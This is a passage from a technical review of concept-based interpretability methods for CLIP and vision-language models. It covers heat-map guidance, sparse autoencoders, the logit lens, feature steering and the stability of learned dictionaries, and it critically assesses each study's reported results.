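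With 1,500 training images, guiding one vision transformer's heat maps toward concepts raised its accuracy from 16.1% to 26.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong. Using outlines of the whole object instead of concepts gave 24.1%. In a separate ablation, the full method reached 24.1%. Accuracy stayed the same without the term that draws the heat map into the concepts, but fell to 19.1% without the term that suppresses the rest of the image. Guiding heat maps can therefore make a classifier more robust, but on this test the benefit came mainly from ignoring the background rather than from attending to particular parts.

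### Overlapping and missing concepts

DEAL's loss favours separate maps even when the correct ones overlap. GPT-3.5's list for the bald eagle includes both "large, hooked beak" and "yellow feet and beak", although the prompt asked for features with minimum overlap. Suppose four cells contain the beak, the feet, the rest of the head and the body, in that order. The correct maps are $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5,0,0)$, and the distance between them is 1. If the map for "yellow feet and beak" drops the beak and becomes $(0,1,0,0)$, the distance rises to 2, so the $\lambda$ term favours the wrong map. This especially affects colours and textures, because a "tan fur coat" covers much of the same area as a dog's ears and chest.

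A listed concept may also be missing from the photograph. In a close-up of an eagle's head, the map for "long, broad wings" should be empty. But if it covers the beak and the map for "white head" covers the rest, the two maps are further apart than before and their average can be closer to the category map. Both terms then reward the model for marking the beak as wings.

This situation may be common. When Elisha and colleagues checked their list against ImageNet photographs, the segmentation system found a given concept in only 29% of images on average. The true share is probably higher, since the system tends to miss parts that cover less than 2% of the image, such as a distant bird's beak. Their method skips concepts that the system can't find, but DEAL has no such check.

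The category map can also be wrong. If CLIP recognises eagles partly by the sky behind them, the $\gamma$ term keeps some of the concept maps on the sky. The term also doesn't hold the category map fixed, so training could move that map towards bad concept maps instead of correcting them.

### Is the fault in CLIP or in the heat map?

A map depends on both the model and the method used to draw it, so CLIP's muddled maps may not be enough to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the model can't distinguish fine-grained concepts.

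*Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on the same unchanged CLIP ViT-B/16. It reports that attention in CLIP is extremely sparse, so a method that relies on it can miss relevant patches. Its alternative starts from the value vectors in the last attention layer, weights the channels by their gradients, and replaces the usual attention weights with more evenly spread ones.

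On 12,419 ImageNet photographs with object masks, the highest point of the new map lay inside the object 89% of the time. The figure was 47% for GAME, the method that DEAL uses for ViT-B/32, and 18% for Grad-CAM. The new maps were also better at identifying the pixels that CLIP's classifications depend on. Restoring the pixels they highlighted raised classification accuracy more than restoring those highlighted by GAME, and deleting them lowered it more.

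*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) also shows coherent object maps from an unchanged CLIP ViT-B/32, though its evidence consists of visual examples. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) separates CLIP's activations for different objects without fine-tuning, but acknowledges that biases and other factors can still affect the scores.

A map in the wrong place is therefore weak evidence that CLIP itself confuses concepts. However, these studies mainly concern whole objects, and finding an eagle is easier than finding its beak. Zhao and colleagues also found signs that CLIP treats a phrase much like the sum of its words. For 60 photographs, they compared the map for a phrase such as "young horse" with the sum of the maps for its two words, and the average cosine similarity was 0.975. In the photograph with the young horse, the phrase's map still highlighted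 the other horses. Similarly, a map for "yellow beak" might include the eagle's yellow feet.

DEAL compares maps drawn with the same method, GAME, so the better fit to the part masks reflects a change in the model. But training also used GAME, so the model may have learned to represent parts more clearly, or it may only have learned attention and gradients that produce better GAME maps. The higher localizability is some evidence for clearer representation, because the insertion curve measures how the model responds to altered images. Drawing the trained model's maps with a different method would be a stronger test.

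### Sparsity during contrastive training

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) tried to give each concept its own feature, which separate heat maps don't do. They trained a CLIP model from scratch with an output layer 72 times wider, so that each embedding has 55,296 numbers instead of 768, and applied ReLU to set negative values to zero.

The contrastive loss depends on dot products. In ordinary CLIP, rotating all image and text vectors together leaves them unchanged, so nothing ties concepts to particular coordinates. With a ReLU on the outputs, most rotations would produce negative values, which the model can't output.

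ReLU also encourages sparsity. If all values are non-negative, every feature active in both an image and a wrong caption raises their similarity, and no other feature can cancel that increase. An eagle photograph and the caption "a tabby cat" can have a similarity of zero only if they share no active features.

In small-scale tests, both changes were necessary. ReLU alone lowered accuracy, and widening alone left every feature active. Imposing sparsity directly, with an L1 penalty or TopK, worked worse than ReLU, probably because it restricted the model too early in training. Lowering the maximum for the scale factor $t$ in the loss made the embeddings sparser, although Qin and colleagues cannot fully explain why.

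They then trained large models on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. "Sparse+" is the version with the lower maximum for $t$.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active features | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Average accuracy, six general datasets | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Average accuracy, six fine-grained datasets | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
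| Right caption ranked first | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |
| Right image ranked first | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |

Classification hardly suffered, but matching images to captions got worse. Qin and colleagues suggest that the sparse models mostly represent an image's main subject, while captions often mention several subjects. That would make small or secondary concepts harder to find. The wider layer also adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, so the gains in classification may not come from sparsity.

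Most of the features respond to both images and text, unlike those that Papadimitriou and colleagues found by using autoencoders on models that were already trained, so they are easy to name by the words that activate them most. When Qin and colleagues attached the Sparse+ encoder to a language model, they could change "dog" to "cat" in the description by suppressing the dog features and boosting the cat features. Strongly boosting many features caused the answers to degenerate.

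They measured each feature's coherence as the average similarity of the images that activate it. On ImageNet the score was 0.559 for Sparse+, 0.519 for an autoencoder applied to a finished CLIP model, and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. The advantage is modest, and because the autoencoder was applied to a smaller CLIP model, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. As with the monosemanticity score, narrow categories score higher than properties such as "yellow".

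Some features still mix concepts. One is most active on the word "conjunctivitis" but is also active on pictures of eye makeup. The descriptions are also long, since Sparse+ has about 280 active features on a typical web image. The features belong to the image-level embedding, and Qin and colleagues didn't test whether they can be located within the image.

### Keeping features during fine-tuning

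Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, start from a finished CLIP model and try to keep the features it already has. Their method, SAE-FT, first trains a TopK autoencoder on the original model's image embeddings and then freezes it. While the image encoder learns to classify ImageNet, the autoencoder compares its embeddings before and after the change:

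$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda_1\big\|\Delta\mathbf{h}-D\,\Delta\mathbf{z}\big\|^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k:\,z_k^{\text{old}}=0}\big|z_k^{\text{new}}\big|$$

Here $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ is the change in an image's embedding, $\Delta\mathbf{z}$ is the change in its feature activations, and $D$ contains the $p$ feature directions. The $\lambda_1$ term penalises changes that the dictionary can't express. The $\lambda_2$ term penalises activating features that were inactive on that image in the original model. Features that were already active can become stronger or weaker without this penalty.

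For example, the original CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. Its "schooner" feature was the most active, followed by "pirate ship". After SAE-FT, both features were still active, but "pirate ship" was stronger and the model answered correctly.

The table compares SAE-FT with ordinary fine-tuning and with an L2 penalty on $\Delta\mathbf{h}$, all on CLIP ViT-B/16. The right-hand column gives the average accuracy on four altered or harder versions of ImageNet.

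| Model | Active features shared with original | Variance the old dictionary misses | ImageNet | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100% | 22% | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19% | 128% | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| L2 penalty | 67% | 23% | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 78% | 25% | 82.9% | 64.6% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the old dictionary reconstructed the embeddings less accurately than their average would have. SAE-FT kept far more of the features and was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, but the L2 penalty was almost as accurate as SAE-FT and needed no dictionary. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that SAE-FT gains little over such simple penalties, and argue that its main benefit is control over which features change.

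That control depends on the autoencoder's settings. Doubling the number of active features from 16 to 32 without retuning the penalties reduced accuracy on ImageNet-A from 52.6% to 46.3%, below the original CLIP's 50.0%.

SAE-FT preserves whatever separation the autoencoder found but doesn't add any. If a single feature covers both "white head" and "yellow beak", the $\lambda_2$ term discourages the model from activating a separate feature for the beak. Morelli and colleagues didn't test heat maps or parts, so it is unclear whether the preserved features stay in the right place in the image.

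### What a retrained model reveals about the original

A clear map from DEAL describes the retrained model. It doesn't show whether the original CLIP used the beak or had information about it. Fine-tuning may have brought out information that CLIP already had, or added new information from about a million labelled photographs. Qin and colleagues also warn that findings from their sparse models don't transfer directly to existing CLIP models. Someone who needs to explain a CLIP model already in use therefore can't just study a clearer one instead.

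The frozen autoencoder in SAE-FT suggests a way to check how much training has changed a model. One could apply a dictionary from the original CLIP to the DEAL-trained model and count the features the two models share. If the overlap were as low as after ordinary fine-tuning, DEAL's maps would be weak evidence about the original model. The overlap is hard to guess from the published settings, because Li and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.0000005 in the paper and 0.00005 in its supplement. Morelli and colleagues used 0.00001, which lies between the two.

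## How are concepts found in models that write text?

Most of the methods so far search the embeddings of an image encoder. A text-generating model such as LLaVA converts the encoder's patch tokens into image tokens and passes them to a language model. LLaVA-1.5 turns a photograph into 576 image tokens, one for each square of a 24 × 24 grid, and passes them through the language model's 32 layers. "Yellow beak" could have a direction in any of those layers, at an image token or at a word.

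### One stream for images and words

Each layer of the language model updates the vector at position $p$ by adding to it:

$$\mathbf{h}^p_{l+1}=\mathbf{h}^p_l+\mathbf{a}^p_l+\mathbf{m}^p_l$$

The attention term $\mathbf{a}^p_l$ brings in information from this position and earlier ones, and $\mathbf{m}^p_l$ comes from a small network that processes each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and image tokens and words share it.

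With causal attention, each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. If the image comes before the question, the image tokens can't use information from the question. The vectors for an eagle's beak in the image are therefore the same whether or not the user asks about the beak.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix with one row for each entry in its vocabulary. This gives every entry a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next word. Researchers can use the same matrix to name directions, so they don't need CLIP's text encoder.

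### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020, applies this matrix to vectors from any layer and any position. For an image token with vector $\mathbf{h}$, the probability of word $v$ is

$$p(v\mid\mathbf{h})=\frac{e^{\mathbf{u}_v\cdot\mathbf{h}}}{\sum_w e^{\mathbf{u}_w\cdot\mathbf{h}}}$$

where $\mathbf{u}_v$ is the matrix row for that word. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and a token on the eagle's beak has dot products of 3 with "beak", 1 with "head" and 0 with "sky". The probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Computing the probability of "beak" for every image token gives a heat map.

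*Encoded but Unused* (2026) shows an example from LLaVA. Image tokens from a white plate decode to nothing informative in the early layers, but from the middle layers on they decode to the object, "plate", and its attributes, "white" and "round".

Image tokens are harder to decode in other models. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that in a small Qwen2-VL model, only 6.5% of image tokens decoded to the correct object name, even in the best layer. In LLaVA, information about the whole image, such as the number of objects, sometimes appeared at background tokens. But LLaVA's tokens also hold local information. Removing an object's tokens and their neighbours, about 33 in total, made the model worse at identifying the object than removing 40 random tokens did.

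A poor reading may come from the logit lens itself, because its vocabulary matrix is designed for the last layer's output at positions where the model is about to write a word. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that image tokens in late layers often decoded to commas, "a" or "in". Removing a component common to text made the same tokens decode to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". *LatentLens* (2026) compares image tokens with stored vectors of words taken from full sentences, instead of using the matrix. Across 15 models, this made most image tokens interpretable at every layer, while the logit lens substantially underestimated how many were. So if the logit lens doesn't show "beak", that is weak evidence that the concept is missing.

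### Training image tokens to match words

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, changed the model to make the logit lens work better. They argue that the lens works poorly on image tokens because ordinary training checks predictions only at the words of the answer, so it never directly rewards a final-layer image token for matching a word. They also argue, less convincingly, that image tokens lose their local content as they mix with text. This can't be the whole explanation, since image tokens can't draw on the text after them.

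Their Logit Lens Loss, published in February 2026, adds this reward. Let $P$ be the set of all image tokens and $P'$ those inside a box around the object. For a word $v$ that describes the object, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s\in P'}\log p(v\mid\mathbf{h}_s)\;-\;\frac{1}{|P\setminus P'|}\sum_{s\notin P'}\log\big(1-p(v\mid\mathbf{h}_s)\big)$$

If "eagle" has a probability of 0.5 at every token inside the box and 0.1 at every token outside, the loss is $0.69+0.11=0.80$. Raising the first probability to 0.9 and lowering the second to 0.01 reduces the loss to about 0.12.

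This training isn't unsupervised, because it needs a human-drawn bounding box and a matching word or phrase for each object. The boxes came from COCO and from RefCOCO, which pairs objects in COCO photographs with phrases that describe them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters:

| Test | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With Logit Lens Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of heat map and object, RefCOCO | 63.2% | 65.1% | 71.2% |
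| Overlap of heat map and object, RefCOCOg | 53.2% | 54.5% | 65.9% |
| Saying correctly whether an object is present | 86.8% | 90.5% | 93.9% |
| The same, after training only on RefCOCO data | 86.8% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| Median error in pointing to an object's centre | 7.07 pixels | 6.95 pixels | 6.30 pixels |

The improvement in the heat maps is expected because the loss trains them directly. The last two rows are stronger evidence because the model had not been trained on those tasks. The maps still had problems in crowded scenes.

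The boxes may do harm for fine-grained concepts. With the phrase "a woman in a blue shirt", the method applies the loss separately to "woman", "blue" and "shirt". If all three share the box around the woman, the loss trains tokens on her face to predict "blue" and tokens on a blue car elsewhere not to, which would entangle the colour with the person.

### Factorising the vectors behind a word

Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, looked for concepts at the words instead of the image tokens. They choose a word, such as "dog", and collect images for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain it. For each image, they take the vector from which the model predicts "dog", just before the final step that turns it into a word. About 3,700 of these vectors form the columns of a matrix $Z$, which the method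 factorises into 20 concepts:

$$\min_{U,\,V\ge0}\;\|Z-UV\|^2+\lambda\sum_{k,i}V_{ki},\qquad\|\mathbf{u}_k\|\le1$$

The columns $\mathbf{u}_k$ of $U$ are concept directions, and $V_{ki}$ is the strength of concept $k$ in image $i$. The strengths can't be negative, but the directions can have negative coordinates. This is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (Semi-NMF).

Each concept then gets two descriptions, the five images that activate it most and the words that the vocabulary matrix assigns to its direction. For "dog", the concepts included black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies, running, and hot dogs.

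To test the words, Parekh and colleagues used CLIP to compare new photographs with the words of each photograph's strongest concept. They also measured what share of a concept's words also belonged to another concept, on average. If a concept has five words and shares two of them with another, their overlap is 0.4. These are averages over 30 nouns:

| Method | Match with photograph | Overlap between concepts |
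|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.516 | – |
| Perpendicular directions (PCA) | 0.547 | 0.050 |
| Clustering (k-means) | 0.637 | 0.452 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.631 | 0.156 |
| Human captions | 0.763 | – |

Semi-NMF finds concepts that match the photographs about as well as those from clustering and are much more distinct. Scores were similar when the image encoder had been trained without captions, so the link between concepts and words doesn't depend on CLIP's training.

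In the early layers, the words matched the images no better than random words did. The match improved noticeably between layers 20 and 25 of 32, but the images that activated each concept already formed coherent groups in earlier layers. The concepts may be present there in a form that can't be decoded with the vocabulary matrix, which would be consistent with *LatentLens*.

In a small check with about 160 labelled photographs, all the images that strongly activated the "hot dog" concept showed hot dogs. The share of matching images was 93% for "black dog", 76% for "brown dog" and only 50% for "bulldog", because toy dogs also activated that concept.

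Each dictionary covers a single word, so after finding "black" for "dog", the method has to find it again for "cat". It is also unclear how much of a concept comes directly from the image. If the caption so far is "a black", the vector that predicts "dog" can take the colour from the caption. Parekh and colleagues also applied the method to image tokens, which come before the caption, and found several of the same concepts, which suggests that at least some of them come from the image.

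### A sparse autoencoder inside the language model

In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained one dictionary for all words and images. They used a TopK autoencoder on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT, a newer version of LLaVA with 8 billion parameters. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, of which 256 are active at each token.

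To describe a feature, the researchers find the five images with the highest average activation and black out everything except the most active patches. A larger model with 72 billion parameters then describes what the visible regions have in common, or reports that it can't find anything. A segmentation system outlines whatever fits the description, and they compare the outline with the active region.

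The average IoU was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen images. It was highest for materials, at 0.39, and lowest for colours, at 0.10. The random baseline is easy to beat because most random images don't contain the described object. A better test of location would use other regions of the same images as the baseline.

Zhang and colleagues also steered the model by fixing a feature at a high value and running the remaining layers on the rebuilt vectors. When they did this with a feature for eating, a story about Alice and Bob became one about greed. Such examples are striking, but they were selected. In a broader test, they asked the model what it saw in a blank white image while steering 100 object features one at a time, and only 11 of them changed the answer.

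The researchers also used steering against hallucinations. In one example, LLaVA answered yes to a question about Bolivia although the image showed nothing about it. Boosting a feature for the word "Barcelona" on street signs corrected the answer, which they suggest happened because the model relied more on the image. They also boosted features they call irrelevant in a test on 100 examples, where 9 answers improved, 2 got worse and 89 stayed the same. Since boosting an irrelevant feature can also improve an answer, the Bolivia example is weak evidence that the feature's meaning mattered.

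Sparse autoencoders may also improve less on single neurons in these models than in CLIP. In *Line of Sight* (2025), people rated features in LLaVA-NeXT only slightly more interpretable than neurons. The share of features that responded to both images and text was larger in deeper layers.

### Making features follow regions

Like Spatial-SAE, S²AE (Liao et al., July 2026) is designed to keep heat maps from breaking into pieces, but it works inside a language model. It trains one TopK autoencoder on both the image tokens and the words of Qwen2.5-VL, with added penalties on the image tokens only.

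The method first divides each image into 20 regions. Two patches belong together if they attend to each other strongly, averaged over all layers, and lie close together. The distance between patches $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_{ij}=d^{A}_{ij}\,\big(d^{S}_{ij}\big)^{\alpha}$$

The attention distance $d^{A}$ is small when attention between two patches is strong, and $d^{S}$ is the number of steps between them on the grid. Both are rescaled to between 0 and 1. Since $\alpha$ is only 0.02, attention affects the combined distance far more than grid distance does. For two patches at a twentieth of the maximum grid distance, the combined distance is still 94% of the attention distance. A clustering algorithm then merges the closest patches step by step.

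For each feature $j$ and region $g$, let $s_j^g$ be the square root of the number of patches in the region where the feature is active. Leaving out constant factors, the two penalties are

$$\text{exclusive}=\sum_j\Big(\sum_g s_j^g\Big)^2,\qquad\text{group}=\sum_g\sum_j s_j^g$$

The values below are for four activations arranged in different ways:

| Arrangement | Exclusive | Group |
|---|---|---|
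| One feature on four patches of one region | 4 | 2 |
| One feature on two patches in each of two regions | 8 | 2.8 |
| Four features on one patch each, all in one region | 4 | 4 |

The exclusive penalty discourages a feature from spreading to other regions. Only the group penalty favours one feature that covers a whole region over several that each cover part of it.

The exclusive penalty also discourages some correct features. A "yellow" feature that is active on two patches of an eagle's beak and two of its feet has a penalty of 8. Replacing it with separate features for "yellow beak" and "yellow feet" lowers the penalty to 4. The method therefore favours splitting colours by object part.

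At layer 15, the penalties raised the mIoU between features and their best-matching regions from 0.516, for an ordinary TopK autoencoder, to 0.594. The average gain over four layers was 6 percentage points. The penalized autoencoder still explained more than 99% of the variance, and it used 180 to 215 active features per token instead of 256. Because the reference regions came from the same clustering that the penalties use, not from human outlines, the result shows that training achieved its aim, but not that the features match real objects better.

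An ablation casts doubt on whether the full method makes patches in the same region share more features. Liao and colleagues measured how similar the sets of active features are for these patches. The score was 0.199 without penalties, 0.080 with only the exclusive penalty, 0.211 with only the group penalty, and 0.153 with both. The full method keeps features out of other regions, but patches within a region share fewer features than they do without the penalties.

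### Are visual features less monosemantic?

Liao and colleagues also computed monosemanticity scores for features that respond to both images and text. These scores measure how similar the inputs that activate a feature are. In the ordinary autoencoder at layer 15, the features scored 0.492 on their images and 0.869 on their texts. The researchers conclude that monosemantic concepts are harder to learn from images. This may be true, but SigLIP2, the encoder they used to measure similarity, may place texts closer together than images in general. Comparing the scores with those for random pairs of texts and random pairs of images would help to settle this.

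S²AE raised the two scores to 0.518 and 0.881. However, the share of features that responded only to images grew from 27% to 58%, and their average visual score fell from 0.479 to 0.441. The average visual score across both groups, weighted by size, fell slightly, from about 0.49 to 0.47. This weighted average rose at layer 5 but fell slightly at layers 10 and 20.

A shared stream doesn't guarantee that a feature means the same thing in images and text either. Even with S²AE, only 32% to 37% of the features that responded to both had image and text descriptions that agreed. One feature responded to pictures of pugs and to the word "umpire".

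### Concepts of concepts

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, look for general concepts above specific ones. Matryoshka autoencoders do this by nesting groups of features in one dictionary. SAE++, published in June 2026, trains a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. If $\mathbf{w}_j$ is one of $n$ first-level directions and $\hat{\mathbf{w}}_j$ is its reconstruction, the second-level loss is

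$$\mathcal{L}_2=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\|\mathbf{w}_j-\hat{\mathbf{w}}_j\|^2+\lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}_j\|_1\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{f}_j$ holds the activations of the second-level features. The directions for "truck" and "jeep" can then both activate one second-level feature, "vehicle". Both autoencoders learn together, so the second can also change the directions of the first.

The main test measures the similarity of the images that activate the features in each group. For Qwen3-VL, SAE++ averaged 0.78 on ImageNet and 0.98 on COCO, compared with 0.58 and 0.46 for a Matryoshka autoencoder. But two copies of the same feature would get the maximum score of 1, and the median score for SAE++ was 1.00 on both datasets. Some groups may therefore contain near-duplicates rather than distinct concepts, such as different kinds of vehicle.

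In a steering test, the researchers strengthened or weakened all the features in a group while Qwen3-VL described photographs. Four language models judged whether the concept appeared in the text or disappeared from it:

| Features changed | Concept inserted | Concept removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Matching Matryoshka group | 40.9% | 23.6% |
| Best single feature in the SAE++ group | 59.9% | 34.1% |
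| Whole SAE++ group | 71.0% | 40.1% |

The test included only ten concepts, but the four judges agreed closely, and looking for a concept in a text is fairly easy. However, these features come from Qwen3-VL's image encoder, and the features for Gemma-3 also come from an image encoder. Only the experiments with LLaVA used vectors from the language model.

### Can another model be trusted to describe a feature?

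Descriptions of concepts written by another model are useful guesses but not reliable evidence alone. GPT-4o judged 89% of Zhang and colleagues' descriptions consistent with the highlighted regions, while people accepted 75% of a smaller sample. For two of the six types of concept, GPT-4o accepted at least 90% and people only 60%. An automated judge can therefore overrate a set of descriptions.

The method used to describe features also matters. When Liao and colleagues asked a model to summarise a feature's images directly, it named a common concept for 66.4% of features at layer 5. Their two-step method, which describes each image first, raised this to 98.8%. For a feature that responds to Big Ben, the direct method found no common concept, while the two-step method produced "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire". Both percentages count how often the method produced a description,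 whether or not it was correct, so a method that invented a common concept for every feature would score 100%.

A concept's description can accurately describe the images that activate it most strongly and still be incomplete. Parekh and colleagues' "brown dog" concept also responded to some dark dogs, which its top images and words didn't show. Testing the description on new images could expose such errors.

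A description of the images that activate a feature might not show what the feature does to the model's output. Zhang and colleagues found a feature that responded to pictures of chairs, so "chair" described its images well. But when they boosted the feature, the model wrote a story about a chairman.

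## Are the concepts stable, and does the model use them?

Two dictionaries trained on the same embeddings can contain different features, which researchers can detect by comparing training runs. A feature can also be active on every yellow beak without affecting what the model does with the image. To detect this, researchers have to change the feature and check whether the output changes.

### Comparing two dictionaries

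The training of a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, which depend on a seed. To see how much the seed matters, researchers train several autoencoders that differ in nothing else. Feature 3107 in one run has no connection with feature 3107 in another, so they first pair each direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ with one direction $\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}$ of the other dictionary. The pairing $\pi$ makes the average cosine as high as possible:

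$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\;\frac1c\sum_{i=1}^{c}\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}$$

A dictionary compared with a reordered copy of itself scores 1. If the features for "head", "beak" and "sky" have partners with cosines of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1, the stability is their average, 0.65. Three cosines of 0.65 would give the same score, so the average doesn't show how many features recurred.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two autoencoders for the language model Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity.

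For a vision-language model, average stability was lower, but the most active features were stable. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders with 4,096 features each on SigLIP2 embeddings and found an average stability of 0.16. In a space of 768 dimensions, two sets of 4,096 random directions would score about 0.12, because each direction can be paired with one of the closest among thousands. When they compared only the 512 most active features in each run, which account for nearly all of the activation, stability rose to 0.92. These features also seemed to stay the same when the ratio of images to captions in the training data varied from 5:1 to 1:5, although the evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots.

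These results are reassuring for common concepts such as "red" or "two women". Many of the rarely used features were also coherent, including ones for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts, but they may not appear in another run. A feature for the beak of an uncommon bird would probably be unstable too.

### Directions built from the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make dictionaries more stable by restricting where the directions can point. They first grouped the embeddings into 32,000 clusters. The cluster centres form the rows of a fixed matrix $C$, and the dictionary is

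$$D=WC+\Lambda$$

Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of cluster centres. "Beak" might be 0.6 times the centre of a cluster of eagles' beaks plus 0.4 times the centre of a cluster of gulls' beaks. The relaxed version includes the small correction $\Lambda$, which improves reconstruction by allowing directions slightly outside the range of these averages.

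The table shows the results for dictionaries of 2,000 features on DINOv2. Convex NMF, like Semi-NMF, is an older factorisation method.

| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU | 0.54 | 89.9% |
| L1 penalty | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed Archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89.3% |

The restriction raised stability from 0.54 to 0.93 while barely worsening reconstruction. The relaxed version was also better at recovering known objects. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and tested whether a single feature could detect each object. With SigLIP embeddings, accuracy was 96% for the relaxed version and 83% for TopK. A detector that always answered "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK features had captured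 little about individual objects.

The stability score is open to doubt. In Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode, every direction starts as exactly one cluster centre. If two runs use the same centres, they start with identical dictionaries whatever the seed, and they score highly as long as training doesn't move the directions far. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that the method's stability is an artefact of its initialisation and the metric's design.

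The directions also effectively occupy fewer dimensions, as measured by their stable rank (5.9, compared with 142 for TopK). Fel and colleagues consider this a sign of useful structure, but directions that resemble each other are also easier to match across runs. Two runs that used the same random directions and never trained them would score a perfect 1, so high stability is weak evidence that a dictionary is right.

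### Do different models share concepts?

If concepts reflect the visual world and not one training run, models with different architectures might share them. The Universal SAE (2025) looks for shared concepts by giving several models one list of features. At each training step, it computes feature activations from one model's embedding of an image and uses them to rebuild the embeddings of all the models. Feature 12 can then represent "beak" in every model, with a different direction in each. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) tested the Universal SAE on a standard image classifier (ViT), SigLIP and DINOv2. It explained 61% of the variance when it rebuilt a model's embeddings from that model's own activations, but only 20% when the activations came from another model.

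Zhu and Luo's own method, published in November 2026, uses the same directions for all models. A fixed random matrix first gives every model's embeddings the same length, and one encoder turns the results into activations $\mathbf{z}_i$. A gate $\mathbf{g}$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, then divides the activations between a shared dictionary and a private one for model $i$:

$$\mathbf{h}_i\approx D_{\text{shared}}(\mathbf{g}\odot\mathbf{z}_i)+D_i\big((1-\mathbf{g})\odot\mathbf{z}_i\big)$$

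The symbol $\odot$ means feature-by-feature multiplication. A feature with a gate value of 0.9 contributes mostly through the shared dictionary. Training also encourages different models to produce similar activations for the same image.

The shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variance, and the shared and private dictionaries together explained 60%. An ordinary autoencoder for a single model explained 71%. The three models seem to have much in common, but the training loss separately rewards what the shared dictionary can reconstruct alone, which accounts for some of its advantage over the private ones.

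Zhu and Luo then applied the shared dictionary to CLIP, which they had not used to train it. After they trained a linear map from CLIP's embeddings into the common space, the dictionary explained about half the variance. Training the map can move the embeddings to wherever the dictionary fits best. Repeating the test with an arbitrary dictionary would show how much of the result comes from the map.

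### Do they match supervised concepts?

As a supervised reference, Rocchi and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models, which learn one direction for each labelled concept. They then tested whether an autoencoder's features could rebuild those directions. The calculation is the same as in SpLiCE, except that it rebuilds a supervised direction from features instead of an image from words. The vectors that features can produce with non-negative weights form a cone, and the test is whether the supervised directions lie in or near it. Coverage is the squared length of the rebuilt directions divided by that of the originals.

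The table compares trained TopK autoencoders with untrained, random ones, both on DINOv2 embeddings:

| Measure | Birds, trained | Birds, random | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| Variance of supervised activations predicted | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Agreement on each image's top concepts ($F_1$) | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
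| Average correlation with best-matching concepts | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

Random dictionaries have far higher coverage than trained ones, probably because their directions are spread so widely that they can be combined into almost anything. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that coverage is meaningless without the other measures. The trained dictionaries did better on those measures, but only slightly on bird photographs. A linear combination of many features predicts the supervised concepts well, even when the features are random, but single features seldom correspond to single concepts. The experiments didn't include CLIP. The labels also cover only what people chose to annotate, so a feature that matches no supervised concept isn't necessarily wrong.

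### Changing a feature inside the model

A match with a human concept shows only correlation. TAPAScore edits the image and checks whether the feature responds. To test use, researchers edit the feature and check whether the output responds:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+(s-z_j)\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's activation and $s$ is the value that replaces it. The rest of the network then runs on $\mathbf{h}'$. Setting $s$ to zero, called ablation, removes the feature's contribution. If "yellow beak" has an activation of 0.8, ablation subtracts $0.8\,\mathbf{d}_j$ and leaves everything else unchanged. Steering sets $s$ to a high value. LG-SAE's local edits were similar but didn't pass through CLIP's later layers.

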